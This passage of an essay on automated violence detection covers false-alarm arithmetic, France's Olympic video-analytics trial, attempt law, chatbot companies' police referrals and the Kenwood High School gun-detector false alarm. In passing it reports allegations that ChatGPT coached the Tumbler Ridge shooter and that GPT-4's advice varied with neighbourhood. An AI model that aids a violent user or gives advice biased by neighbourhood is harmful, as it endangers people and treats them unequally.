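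Researchers test such systems on 140 anomalous and 150 normal videos. *Motion-Aware Feature for Improved Video Anomaly Detection* (2019) uses a common measure, the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous frame scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. This measure is fair for comparing two methods, but it doesn't depend on how common anomalies are. Nearly half of the test videos contain an anomaly, whereas a street camera may run for years without recording a murder.

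### Eight events at the Paris Olympics

France has tried video analysis in real stations and streets. A law of 19 May 2023 allowed software to analyse live images around sporting, cultural and recreational events that faced a particular risk of terrorism or serious violence. The main event was the 2024 Olympics and Paralympics. The law ruled out facial recognition and left every decision to a person. It also created an evaluation committee, the Comité d'évaluation, which reported on the trial in *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025). The four participants were the Paris police, the national railway SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the town of Cannes.

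A decree allowed the software to look for eight kinds of event:

- an abandoned object
- the presence or use of a weapon
- a person or vehicle going the wrong way
- a person or vehicle in a forbidden or sensitive area
- a person on the ground after a fall
- a crowd movement
- too many people in one place
- the start of a fire

All eight are proxies for danger, and none requires the software to judge anyone's intent. Unlike the watchbirds, the software couldn't learn while in use, so its definition of an abandoned object stayed the same unless people changed it.

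The committee distinguishes two kinds of false positive. In a *technical* false positive, the software misidentifies what is in the image, such as by mistaking a puddle for a bag. An *operational* false positive matches the settings but doesn't interest the person watching, as when an authorised maintenance worker walks along the tracks. Some cases are hard to classify. If a suitcase stands alone for a minute because its owner is just outside the frame, nobody has abandoned it, but the committee thinks one can still say that the software worked and that a human should check. Sheckley's slaughterman would be an operational false positive, because he does what condition two describes.

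### Buckets, brooms and security guards

The difference between the two kinds matters a great deal in the results from the Olympics:

| Operator and event | Alerts | Technically correct | Relevant | Share relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNCF, abandoned objects | 270 | 102 | 21 | 7.8% |
| RATP, abandoned objects | 193 | 42 | 2 | 1.0% |
| RATP, forbidden areas | 1,546 | 1,222 | 11 | 0.7% |
| RATP, crowd density | 346 | 305 | 1 | 0.3% |

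Of SNCF's 168 technically false alerts, 94 came from station furniture and 35 from causes such as reflections, puddles and lighting. Of the 102 correct alerts, 81 concerned cleaning equipment. SNCF treated an object as potentially relevant if it was dangerous in itself or if nobody could see what was inside, so a suitcase counted but a bucket or a broom didn't. The committee considers it more serious that the software sometimes mistook people who were sitting or keeping still, many of them homeless, for abandoned objects.

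About 79 per cent of RATP's alerts for forbidden areas were technically correct, but RATP counted fewer than one in a hundred as relevant. The second figure may understate the software's value. It was low partly because RATP's stations were full of security and event staff during the Games, who could deal with a problem before anyone at a screen passed it on.

At the Cannes film festival, the software raised 37,194 alarms. Staff dealt with 25,639 of them, and none of these required anyone to go to the scene. Only the detection of people in forbidden areas and of wrong-way movement worked at all, and everyone found in a forbidden area was a security guard from the festival building.

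### Outstretched arms and a blunt sword

Only Cannes tested gun detection, using software from Videtics. Wintics, which supplied the other three organisations, had decided not to offer gun detection because its product wasn't good enough. During the festival, the Videtics software flagged outstretched arms and a person scratching their nose. A gun detector at Kenwood High School in Maryland later raised a similar false alarm over a pupil's bag of crisps. The Videtics software also missed some of the guns police officers were carrying, particularly those held close to the body.

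Results had improved by the Christmas market, after the town used lower cameras and spent more time on the settings. The software now detected toy pistols and the guns of soldiers on anti-terrorist patrol, but it still mistook bag straps and pushchairs for weapons. Police officers followed one alert to the funfair, where they found a blunt katana that somebody had won as a prize. According to the Comité d'évaluation, this was the only alert in all the Cannes tests that anyone went to check.

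Staff in Cannes were right to take the detection of the soldiers' guns as a sign of technical progress. But a soldier on patrol is not a threat, so a better gun detector also produces more operational false positives. One that recognised every gun would flag every armed police officer in town. Engineers could make it ignore people in uniform, but an attacker can wear a uniform, which is also only a proxy for whether someone is a threat.

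The committee also questions how much even a good detector could prevent. A detector can find only visible weapons, and once a weapon is visible, the police would have to arrive very quickly. Sheckley's engineers had the same trouble with the detectors in their police stations.

The software performed worst at detecting falls and fires. In Cannes, it mistook the pavement for a person on the ground. The Paris police gave up detecting falls after early tests in which the software confused people with any object of about the same size. Car headlights, illuminated signs and fountains at sunset set off fire alerts.

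### What the staff liked about it

The software did well at detecting people in forbidden areas, wrong-way movement and crowd density. Committee members found that a single step in the wrong direction could set off an alert. Over the 56 days SNCF used the system, 660 of its 893 alerts about forbidden areas were technically correct. During the Paralympics, the Paris police counted 42 false alerts out of 401 for crowd density. These events are probably easier to detect because a camera can measure them almost directly. A person on a railway track is in danger whatever they intend, so the software has little need to infer intent.

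Some of the good figures partly reflect cautious settings. RATP set the speed threshold for crowd-movement alerts so high that the software raised none during the Olympics. It is unclear whether the software missed any crowd movements, because counting false negatives would have required people to watch all the footage, and the four organisations rarely checked even a sample. The trial therefore produced many figures on precision but hardly any on missed events. The committee had wanted staff to stage incidents, such as leaving a bag or walking into a forbidden area.

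Overall, the committee found the system's practical value limited but real. It was most useful where there were too few people to cover the ground, such as on a large uninhabited island near the Olympic site at Vaires-sur-Marne. SNCF staff intervened four times during the Games because of an alert, three times for people in forbidden areas and once for an abandoned object.

The people who used the software liked it more than you might expect from these numbers. SNCF has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen people to watch them, so almost any help in choosing a screen is welcome. Five of its six video operators wanted the trials to continue. One told the committee that the false alerts didn't bother him because he always understood what had caused them. Some staff in Paris and Cannes were discouraged at first by the many useless alerts, but became more positive as the settings improved.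 A member of the Paris police was less enthusiastic, saying that the software might be the future but wasn't the present.

I think the operators' view is reasonable for their job. A false alert takes them a few seconds at a screen, and they can dismiss a bucket at a glance.

### France extends the trial to 2030

The first trial ended on 31 March 2025. Parliament had tried to extend it through a transport security law, but the Constitutional Council ruled that April that the extension was unrelated to the original bill, according to La Quadrature du Net (2025), a digital rights group that opposes the technology. A March 2026 law on the 2030 Winter Olympics revived the trial until the end of 2027. By May the government was asking for three more years, in a wider security bill called RIPOST.

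Both sides relied on the Olympic results. In the Senate, Marie-Pierre de La Gontrie said that the software didn't work for crowd movements or weapons and was uneven for abandoned objects, while the interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, called it indispensable, according to Public Sénat's *Loi « RIPOST »*. In the lower house, Vicot, Saulignac and colleagues, in *Amendement N°CL318*, persuaded a committee to delete the extension by arguing that evaluations had shown the system was ineffective. The Assemblée nationale published an amendment to restore the extension on the grounds that the same trial had demonstrated the system's operational relevance.

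Each side can find support in the evaluation, depending on which of the eight events it picks. According to Clubic's *Drones, vidéos, reconnaissance faciale… comment la police surveille vraiment les manifestations* (2026), Stéphane Peu, the deputy who reported on security at the Games, cited only one case in which the software had proved useful, involving a lost mushroom picker.

The final text, which the Assemblée nationale (2026) published in July, keeps the extension and continues the trial until 31 December 2030. It also adds buildings and public places particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence, either permanently or because of exceptional circumstances. Başhoruz (2026) reports in *France : le Conseil constitutionnel valide l’essentiel du projet de loi RIPOST* that the transport minister mentioned the Gare du Nord in Paris, airports and Marseille's main station as possible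 sites.

The Constitutional Council approved the change in August but limited each authorisation for a permanently threatened site to three months, renewable. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) objects that renewals could make the surveillance almost permanent. The group also notes that Parliament left out a proposal to legalise the software in shops. In October, lawyers were still waiting for the interior minister's list of sites.

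Blatrix Contat (2026) found in *Le financement du déploiement de la vidéoprotection* that the evaluation of France's ordinary, publicly funded video surveillance also remains incomplete and lacks a suitable performance indicator.

Moving the software from a concert to a station that is open every day has statistical as well as legal effects. Nothing serious happens at the station on most days, so a larger share of the alarms will be false even if the software is just as accurate.

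### Fifty murders in 365 million checks

The same effect is much stronger for murder, because murder is so rare. Suppose a machine detects murder far more accurately than the French software detected abandoned bags. In a city of one million people with 50 murders a year, it checks each person once a day, which makes 365 million checks a year. For simplicity, assume that each murder falls within exactly one check and that all other checks are equally likely to cause a false alarm.

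If the machine detects 99 per cent of murders, it raises 49.5 correct alarms a year on average. If it raises one false alarm per 100,000 harmless checks, it also raises about 3,650 false ones. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is then:

49.5 ÷ (49.5 + 3,650) ≈ 1.3 per cent

The machine misses almost no murders and is very rarely wrong about any one person, but about 74 of every 75 alarms are false because the base rate of murder is so low. For each murder there are 7.3 million checks, which produce 73 false alarms at a rate of one per 100,000.

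| False alarms per harmless check | False alarms a year | Correct alarms a year | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 36,500 | 49.5 | 0.14% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3,650 | 49.5 | 1.3% |
| 1 in 1 million | 365 | 49.5 | 12% |
| 1 in 10 million | 36.5 | 49.5 | 58% |

Catching every murder instead of 99 per cent of them would barely change these figures, but halving the false-alarm rate nearly doubles precision when precision is low. Precision also falls in a safer city, to about 0.3 per cent with 10 murders a year and one false alarm per 100,000 checks.

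It would also be hard to prove that a machine was this good. To be 95 per cent confident that the false-alarm rate is below one in 100,000, a tester needs to run about 300,000 harmless cases without a false alarm. Current tests fall far short of that. Even the lowest false-positive rate in *VESSI*, 6 per cent of frames, would mean about 22 million false alarms a year in the imaginary city.

These figures also depend on what counts as one check. A camera can analyse a scene every second. If the machine checked each person 60 times a day with the same false-alarm rate per check, it would raise 219,000 false alarms a year, and its precision would fall to about 0.02 per cent. In practice, the checks wouldn't be independent. A pushchair that looks like a gun now will probably still look like one a second later, and engineers can merge the repeated alerts. RATP similarly set a minimum of 30 seconds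 between alerts of the same kind from the same area. A manufacturer who advertises one false alarm per 100,000 checks should therefore define a check.

A machine with low precision can still be useful. In the example, 3,650 false alarms a year is ten a day for the whole city. If an operator only had to look at a screen after each one, a small team could cope, and most people would probably accept that in return for a chance to prevent 49 murders. But if the machine responded to each alarm with an electric shock, it would shock ten innocent people a day.

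### What the last 15 murders cost

In Sheckley's story, Gelsen estimates that watchbirds without learning circuits would stop 70 per cent of murders. In the imaginary city, that would be 35 murders stopped and 15 missed. Because his estimate is of murders stopped rather than detected, the calculation has to assume that a watchbird stops every murder it detects.

If we also assume that only murderers give off the brain wave, as the story seems to imply, stopping the first 35 murders produces no false alarms. The other 15 killers don't give off the signal, so the learning circuits have to search the whole population for them by other signs. If the circuits find all 15 and raise one false alarm per 100,000 checks, the city gets 3,650 false alarms, or about 243 for each extra murder stopped. At one false alarm per million checks, it gets about 24 for each extra murder stopped.

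The average over all 50 murders is 73 false alarms per murder stopped, which understates the problem because every false alarm comes from the search for the last 15. The rate of one false alarm per 100,000 checks may also be optimistic. The best available sign does not reveal these killers, so a designer determined to catch them all might have to accept weaker evidence. At one false alarm per 10,000 checks, each extra murder stopped would come with about 2,400 false alarms.

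Whether the circuits are worth adding depends on what a false alarm does. If one false alarm in 243 led to a death, the circuits would kill 15 innocent people a year, as many as they would save. A rate that high isn't absurd for watchbirds, whose false alarms killed the old man with the newspaper and the surgeon's patient.

### Checking fewer people

A designer can raise the base rate by checking only situations that already look dangerous, for example after an emergency call or when a fight breaks out. Suppose a million such situations occur each year and include 40 of the 50 murders. The base rate rises from one in 7.3 million to one in 25,000. With the same error rates as before, the machine detects 39.6 murders and raises 10 false alarms, a precision of about 80 per cent.

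This is a huge improvement, but the machine now has no chance of stopping the other 10 murders. The false-alarm rate would also almost certainly rise, because a fight looks much more like a murder than a person buying bread does:

| False alarms per harmless situation | False alarms a year | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 80% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 0.4% |

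The search in the last row is less precise than checking everybody. A narrower search improves precision only if, roughly, the base rate rises by a larger factor than the false-alarm rate. Here the base rate rises about 290-fold, so the search no longer improves precision once the machine raises a false alarm in more than about one situation in 340.

The designer's choice of situations also matters. If the machine operated only in neighbourhoods with many past murders, residents would face nearly all the false alarms, including the great majority who never hurt anyone. A language model might make this imbalance worse, since the neighbourhood seemed to affect some models' advice on the doorbell videos.

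French transport operators need the software most at night, when most people who enter forbidden areas of the railway do so, but the Comité d'évaluation found that it worked much less well in the dark.

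## Deciding what the machine may do when it finds a match

The harm from a wrong match depends mostly on what the machine may do next. When the French software flagged a bucket as an abandoned object, an operator glanced at a screen and moved on, but a watchbird that makes a mistake knocks somebody down. The same definition of murder can therefore be good enough for one response and much too loose for another.

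### Arresting a man outside a post office

A machine meant to prevent murder acts before one has happened, so it usually has to look for attempted murder instead. In English law, the Criminal Attempts Act 1981 requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory", and the courts have sometimes held that an attempt begins surprisingly late.

In *R v Campbell* (1991), police arrested a man within a yard of a post office door. He was carrying an imitation gun and a threatening note, but the Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for attempted robbery because he had not gone in. In *R v Geddes* (1996), staff found a man in the boys' toilets of a school where he had no right to be, and his rucksack held a kitchen knife, rope and masking tape. The court quashed his conviction for attempted false imprisonment because he had never approached a pupil. In *R v Jones* (1990), a man bought a shotgun,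 shortened its barrel, got into his rival's car and pointed the loaded gun at him. The court treated the first two steps as only preparation, but it upheld his conviction for attempted murder, although his lawyers argued that he still had to release the safety catch and pull the trigger.

A watchbird that waited for an attempt in this sense could stop Greco only as he took aim, which might leave it a second to act. It could act sooner under the Model Penal Code, which requires a "substantial step" that strongly corroborates the person's criminal purpose, such as lying in wait for the victim, following them or scouting the place. Campbell would probably have been guilty under that test.

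It seems a machine could check for these acts, but private detectives also follow people and wait outside their houses. The Code also requires proof of criminal purpose, which a camera can't provide. It gives a defence to people who voluntarily abandon their plan, but a machine that intervenes at the first substantial step removes their chance to do so. English law has no such defence once an attempt is complete.

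However, attempt law decides whom to punish, and the rules on stopping people are looser. An English constable may arrest someone they reasonably suspect is about to commit an offence, and anyone may use reasonable force to prevent a crime. The police could therefore lawfully stop Campbell at the door even though he had not yet attempted a robbery. Parliament has also made some earlier steps crimes, such as threatening to kill someone or having a gun with intent to endanger life. A designer who wants the machine to act early can have it look for one of those crimes instead of stretching the definition of murder.

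### Predicting people instead of acts

Some systems are designed to predict much further in advance who will kill. In April 2025, the civil liberties group Statewatch published documents about a UK Ministry of Justice study called the Homicide Prediction Project, later renamed "Sharing data to improve risk assessment". Analysts combined police and government records to see whether they could better identify people likely to commit a homicide. The data-sharing agreement listed markers of mental health, addiction and self-harm, which officials expected to have significant predictive power. Statewatch believed the data included people without convictions, some of them victims of crime. The ministry denied this and said the project was only for research.

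A tool like this matches a person rather than an act, so its output doesn't include a victim, place or time. The past cases used to train it determine what counts as homicide. If those cases are convictions, the tool learns to predict convictions, which leaves out killers the police never caught and may group a mercy killing with a contract killing. Officials can't arrest someone because of a score, but a probation officer could use it to arrange closer supervision or more help.

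Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned using AI systems to predict the risk that a person will commit a crime if the prediction relies solely on profiling or on personality traits. The ban doesn't cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

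The word "solely" is open to dispute. A police force might argue that the ban doesn't cover a tool that also uses old convictions, and a critic might answer that a conviction for burglary isn't a fact about a future murder. A machine that reacts to a man pointing a gun is less likely to fall under the ban, because it responds to what he is doing. The brain wave that Sheckley's watchbirds detect is harder to classify, because it is neither an act nor a personality trait. But EU law defines profiling broadly enough to include automated evaluation of personal data to predict behaviour, so a watchbird that relied on the brain wave alone might well be illegal in the EU.

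### From a log entry to an electric shock

The responses open to a designer run from keeping a record to using force. Each makes different demands on the definition:

| Response | Harm if the match is wrong | What the definition has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Log the event | Loss of privacy | Pick out anything that might matter later; crude proxies will do |
| Ask a person to review it | A stranger reads or watches something private | Pick out signs that a reviewer can check, and pass on their context |
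| Tell the police | A visit, a search or an arrest | State how credible and how near the danger must be |
| Use force | Injury or death | Settle intention, unlawfulness and necessity with no one to ask |

Acting on a match requires more confidence when a mistake would do more harm. Let p be the probability that the match is correct, b the harm that acting prevents if it is correct, and c the harm that acting does if it is wrong. Acting does more good than harm on average if p × b is greater than (1 − p) × c, that is, if p is greater than c ÷ (b + c).

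Suppose that a shock always stops the murderer but kills one person in 100. If only deaths matter and each counts as 1, b is 1 and c is 0.01, so the machine should act whenever p is above about 1 per cent. At that threshold, it would shock 99 innocent people for each murderer, and about one of them would die for each life it saved. If every shock were lethal, the threshold would be 50 per cent.

Most people would probably reject both thresholds as far too low. The calculation leaves out pain and fear and counts killing a bystander as no worse than failing to save a victim. It also compares the shock only with doing nothing. A loudspeaker announcement that the police were coming might have stopped Dinelli, and English courts would ask whether the force was necessary before asking whether it was proportionate.

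At the other end of the table, the same calculation justifies reading almost any slightly suspicious message, because the harm of one reading is small. But a company that reads millions of messages does a kind of harm that can't be seen in any single reading.

### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooter

Chatbot companies already use every response in the table except force. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process for ChatGPT. Automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff review it in context. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation using structured criteria. If the investigators find an imminent and credible risk to other people, the company tells the police.

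In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in the small Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, and staff reviewed it. OpenAI banned the account but didn't contact the police, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (February 2026). On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed two relatives at home and then five children and an education assistant at the local secondary school. The attack wounded another 27 people, according to Global News' *B.C. government pursues legal action against OpenAI after Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*.

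OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), told Canadian ministers in a letter that the company had not referred the account because reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral. The company had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, it would have referred the account.

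So the software flagged this user, and the false negative came later, when people compared the case with a definition of a reportable threat. They may have applied that definition correctly, since an attack eight months away is hardly imminent. If so, even with better detection, a call would have required a different definition.

British Columbia gives a less flattering account in a lawsuit it filed in California in September 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the province alleges that the reviewers did find a credible risk and recommended a referral, but OpenAI's leadership declined because the case fell short of a "higher threshold". No court has ruled on the allegation, but if it is true, the reviewers' judgment was better than the rule leadership used to override it.

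Two other weaknesses had little to do with the threshold. OpenAI had a system to catch banned users who return, but the company discovered Van Rootselaar's second ChatGPT account only after the police released the shooter's name. O'Leary also wrote that the company had begun refining its criteria several months before the letter, possibly before the attack. A looser rule helps with old cases only if someone applies it to them, and she didn't say whether anyone had.

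Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* reports the province's claim that a single call to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police could have prevented the shooting. A call might have, depending on what officers found and what the law let them do in the summer of 2025, when the shooter may have committed no crime. The cybersecurity writer Bruno (2026), in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, warns against assuming that one report would certainly have worked.

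OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or a little over two a day, from a service that O'Leary said had hundreds of millions of users. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and didn't say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, but without data on outcomes, nobody outside the company can work out the precision of the new criteria, let alone how many dangerous users they still miss.

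OpenAI has also added a milder response. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when someone seems fixated on seriously hurting another person, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. A novelist who loses a chat suffers much less than one the police visit, so the company can use a looser definition for this response.

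### A threat written to Claude

On 26 September 2026, a 30-year-old woman in Florida who used Anthropic's Claude as a diary wrote that she was going to "shoot up the sheriff's". Early the next day, a message from the same account mentioned a new gun, according to Asianet Newsable's *‘I’m Going To Shoot Up The Sheriff’s’*, which cites the arrest report. Claude's safety systems flagged the conversation. According to Business Today, a human reviewer judged the threat credible and reported it, and deputies detained the woman at home without incident.

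In her message, she named a target and a means and said she was about to act, which would have come much closer to meeting OpenAI's old criteria than Van Rootselaar's conversations apparently did. That doesn't make her more dangerous, because people who are venting can be very explicit. A careful killer like Greco would have no reason to tell a chatbot anything, so a definition that depends on explicit statements may pick out people who are blunt rather than people who are dangerous.

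Florida Statute 836.10 makes it a crime to threaten, in writing or electronically, to kill or to carry out a mass shooting or an act of terrorism, so prosecutors don't have to prove an attempt. A machine that reads text can match this crime far more easily than attempted murder, because the threat is in the text. But the statute also requires the person to send, post or transmit the threat "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*.

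It is debatable whether a diary entry to a chatbot meets that condition, but the prosecution can argue that it plainly does. She transmitted the words to a company whose staff may read flagged conversations and whose privacy policy allows disclosure to prevent serious harm. A person could view the entry, and one did. The statute's phrase "may be viewed" does not seem to require that she wanted a reader.

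Her lawyer could answer that people address threats to others, and that she was writing to a machine. On the prosecution's interpretation, the only reader was the one looking for crimes. The same sentence would be a felony in a monitored chatbot but no crime in a paper notebook or a program running on her own computer, even though in all three places it could frighten the sheriff's deputies only if somebody showed it to them.

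Her state of mind matters too. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that the state can punish a threat only if the speaker at least consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would regard the words as threatening violence. Someone who believes that nobody will read her diary can reasonably argue that she took no such risk. The prosecution might reply that everyone knows chatbot companies monitor conversations, but a jury may not believe that.

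In an earlier case under the same statute, OpenAI reported a Florida man, Darren Zhou, who had written to ChatGPT about killing his ex-girlfriend. He pleaded guilty in August 2026 to charges that included written threats to kill, and received eight years' probation. Because of the plea, the court didn't have to decide the contested reading of the law, so the case doesn't settle the point.

Similar reports have led to different results. Police in San Antonio arrested a 22-year-old man after the FBI alerted them to questions he had asked an Anthropic chatbot about shooting at a primary school. Anthropic also reported a user who threatened its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and said he had bought a rifle to the San Francisco police, who did not arrest him. Even after a company finds a threat credible, the police still have to decide separately whether there is a crime and whether there is a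 danger.

### The cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old pupil at Kenwood High School in Maryland, was eating crisps outside with friends after football practice. Omnilert, the software the school used to search camera images for guns, raised an alert, and the company's monitoring staff looked at the image and passed it on. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives most of the times below. The time of dispatch comes from a lawsuit the pupils filed in November 2026, as described in International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

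| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7.04 pm | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7.05–7.06 pm | Two school safety managers and a police sergeant review the alert and cancel it |
| 7.17 pm | The principal reports the original alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local station |
| 7.21 pm | A dispatcher sends officers |
| 7.23 pm | The first officer arrives |

Allen said that about eight police cars turned up and that officers pointed guns at him, made him kneel and handcuffed him, WMAR reports. According to the lawsuit, they did the same to three of his friends. The officers found no gun. Three people whose job was to check such alerts had correctly concluded fifteen minutes earlier that there wasn't one.

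The Baltimore Banner gives the fullest account of what Maryland's Inspector General for Education found. The principal had opened the alert on a phone and enlarged the picture, which could hide the text message announcing the cancellation. The principal noticed the message only after speaking to the police. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The investigators couldn't confirm that staff had attended training before the system went live, because nobody produced attendance records.

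They also found that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, with something protruding slightly beyond his fingers near his hip, rather than simply mistaking a crisp packet for a gun. This pose is a proxy for holding a gun, which is a proxy for intending to shoot. According to the lawsuit, the software put the probability of a gun at 90 per cent. Such a score is unreliable in a place where guns are so rare, and people left out even that much doubt as they passed the alert along. The first officer to arrive was responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

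Judging by the inspector general's figures, alerts seem to have rarely deserved an armed response. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Omnilert's monitors filtered out 96 per cent of the objects that the software flagged, and that fewer than 1 per cent of the alerts they forwarded over two years required anyone to notify the police. If both figures cover the same alerts, fewer than four in every 10,000 flagged objects led to a call. Matthews notes that the other alerts weren't all false positives, because some involved replica guns or objects that were worth checking.

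Allen is Black, and his family believes that race played a part. The inspector general found no bias because the software detects objects and doesn't use race. That is weak evidence that its errors don't vary by race. GPT-4's advice on the doorbell videos varied with the neighbourhood although no prompt mentioned it, and a gun detector could similarly make more mistakes with dark hands or in poor light. Investigators would have to compare false alarms across groups of pupils to check this. Allen's grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white pupils, which can't be determined by testing the software.

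Nine months earlier, in January 2025, the same product had missed a real gun when a pupil at Antioch High School in Nashville shot another pupil dead in the cafeteria. Omnilert's chief executive said that the gun had not been visible to the cameras, according to Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble*. If so, lowering the software's threshold would have caused more false alarms without detecting the gun. An injured pupil is suing the company for failing to make such limits clear.

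### When human review works

People reviewed the alert in all these cases, so the common promise to keep a human in the loop means little by itself. At OpenAI, review failed to produce a referral because the reviewers, or their managers, used a narrow definition. At Kenwood, the reviewers were right, but this made no difference because their decision didn't bind the principal or the police.

The second failure is easier to repair. The school system sends alerts to many staff "for awareness purposes", so people who don't check alerts get a frightening picture before anyone has checked it. It would be safer to send each alert only to the reviewers and tell others once the reviewers have confirmed it. A cancellation should also replace the picture instead of arriving as a separate message. The inspector general recommended that the schools review how many people receive alerts and have everyone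 use the same app. WMAR adds that, according to the investigators, the schools lose control of an alert once the police have it, so any call to the police should first be checked against the record of cancellations.

Reviewers can also trust the machine too much, which psychologists call *automation bias*. Omnilert's monitors had approved the Kenwood image before the three officials rejected it. The officials may have been better at judging the image or known the school better, but they also provided a second, separate check, which is probably worth having before an armed response.

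Time is a harder limit on human review. The Kenwood review took about two minutes, which is quick for a school but too slow to help a grocer facing Dinelli's gun. When someone types a threat to a chatbot, there are often hours or months for a person to read it. A designer can therefore insist on human review for slow threats, but when a man is about to fire, the designer must either let the machine act alone or accept that intervention will sometimes come too late.

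### Lower thresholds and wrongful police contact

After Tumbler Ridge, the pressure was mostly for companies to report more. Canada's culture minister, Marc Miller, called OpenAI's failure to contact the police "an egregious human error", according to CNA's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots*. The case for a lower reporting threshold starts from the difference between eight deaths and an unnecessary police visit, which merely upsets most people who receive one.

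A better argument is that the company and the police know different things. OpenAI can see what a user writes but usually not whether he owns a gun, has attacked anyone before or has frightened his neighbours. The police may know all of this without having seen the conversation. If companies report only cases that look convincing on their own, nobody will combine weak evidence from a conversation with weak evidence held by the police, even when the two together would be strong.

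However, sending police to the wrong person is dangerous. Kenwood shows that a visit can mean drawn guns and handcuffs for children. In Brazil, a farmer spent 54 days in custody after OpenAI passed on conversations in which he allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. He denies guilt. According to Rijo, the farmer's lawyer complained that investigators received only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is correct, they lacked context that might have shown whether he was planning a crime, writing a story or answering a question. The referral may still have saved the boy's life, and a court will have to decide with more evidence than the company had.

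Privacy matters for preventing violence as well as for its own sake. Some people tell a chatbot about violent thoughts because they are ashamed to tell anyone else, and a chatbot can encourage them to get help. If they expect the company to report them to the police, some of them will say nothing or move to a program that nobody monitors. A lower threshold for reporting could therefore reduce the number of dangerous people the company sees.

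Bruno objects both to reporting every disturbing conversation, which would threaten privacy and overwhelm the police, and to a private reporting threshold that outsiders can't examine. The second objection is more pressing, because OpenAI makes only a little over 200 referrals a quarter, spread over many countries, which isn't enough to overwhelm the police yet. OpenAI's first Community Safety Report is due in early 2027, but the company hasn't promised to include referral outcomes or counts by country. Canada's Bill C-34 would make companies publish safety plans with evidence that they work. Prime Minister Mark Carney said in September that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, after media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the shooter, according to Karadeglija (2026), in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*.

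The threshold for a referral and the severity of the response can be set separately. A police force could respond to a weak report with a phone call or a visit from an unarmed officer and a mental health nurse, and send armed officers only when someone has confirmed the report. That would address much of the objection about wrongful contact, though not the one about privacy, and it would depend on the police recognizing that the report is weak.

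### Who answers for a mistake

When a watchbird kills a surgeon's patient by driving the surgeon away, it is not obvious whom to blame. Andreas Matthias called this kind of problem a *responsibility gap* in 2004, writing about machines that learn. Robert Sparrow made it into an argument against autonomous weapons in "Killer Robots" (2007):

1. It is wrong to wage war in a way that leaves nobody responsible for unlawful deaths.
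2. The programmers aren't responsible if they warned of the machine's limits, or if it made a choice that they could neither control nor predict.
3. The commander who deployed it isn't responsible either, because an autonomous weapon chooses its own targets.
4. The machine can't be responsible, because nobody can punish something that can't suffer.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control fully but are too young to bear the blame themselves.

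The third step is the most doubtful. A commander who sends out a machine knowing that it sometimes picks the wrong target is risking other people's lives, and the law often holds people responsible for that. Marcus Schulzke argued in 2013 that responsibility is spread along the chain of command, because officers and politicians decide where a weapon goes and under what restrictions. Sparrow could reply that it is unfair to blame them for a choice they could not foresee. But they could foresee that the machine would make some wrong choices, and they could have decided not to deploy it.

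Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller offered a different reply in 2016. Engineers build bridges to an agreed tolerance, and if a bridge that meets the standard falls in a freak storm, perhaps nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller thought the same could hold for robots. A regulator sets how reliable a machine must be, makers must meet that standard, and users must stay within its limits. Whoever fails in their part is to blame. Some deaths will still be nobody's fault, and people can accept this if the risk was low enough and fairly shared. A family can still receive compensation from the state or the manufacturer, since liability doesn't always require blame.

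The real cases show little sign of a gap in Sparrow's sense. The Kenwood pupils are suing Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual school and police officials, according to the Lawyers’ Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*. British Columbia has sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. But each party can blame another. Omnilert says its system worked as designed by sending a possible threat to people for review. The school system defends its reviewers, who cancelled the alert. The principal hadn't seen the cancellation, and the officers were answering a report of a weapon. Each may have behaved fairly reasonably on what they knew, yet four teenagers were still forced to their knees at gunpoint.

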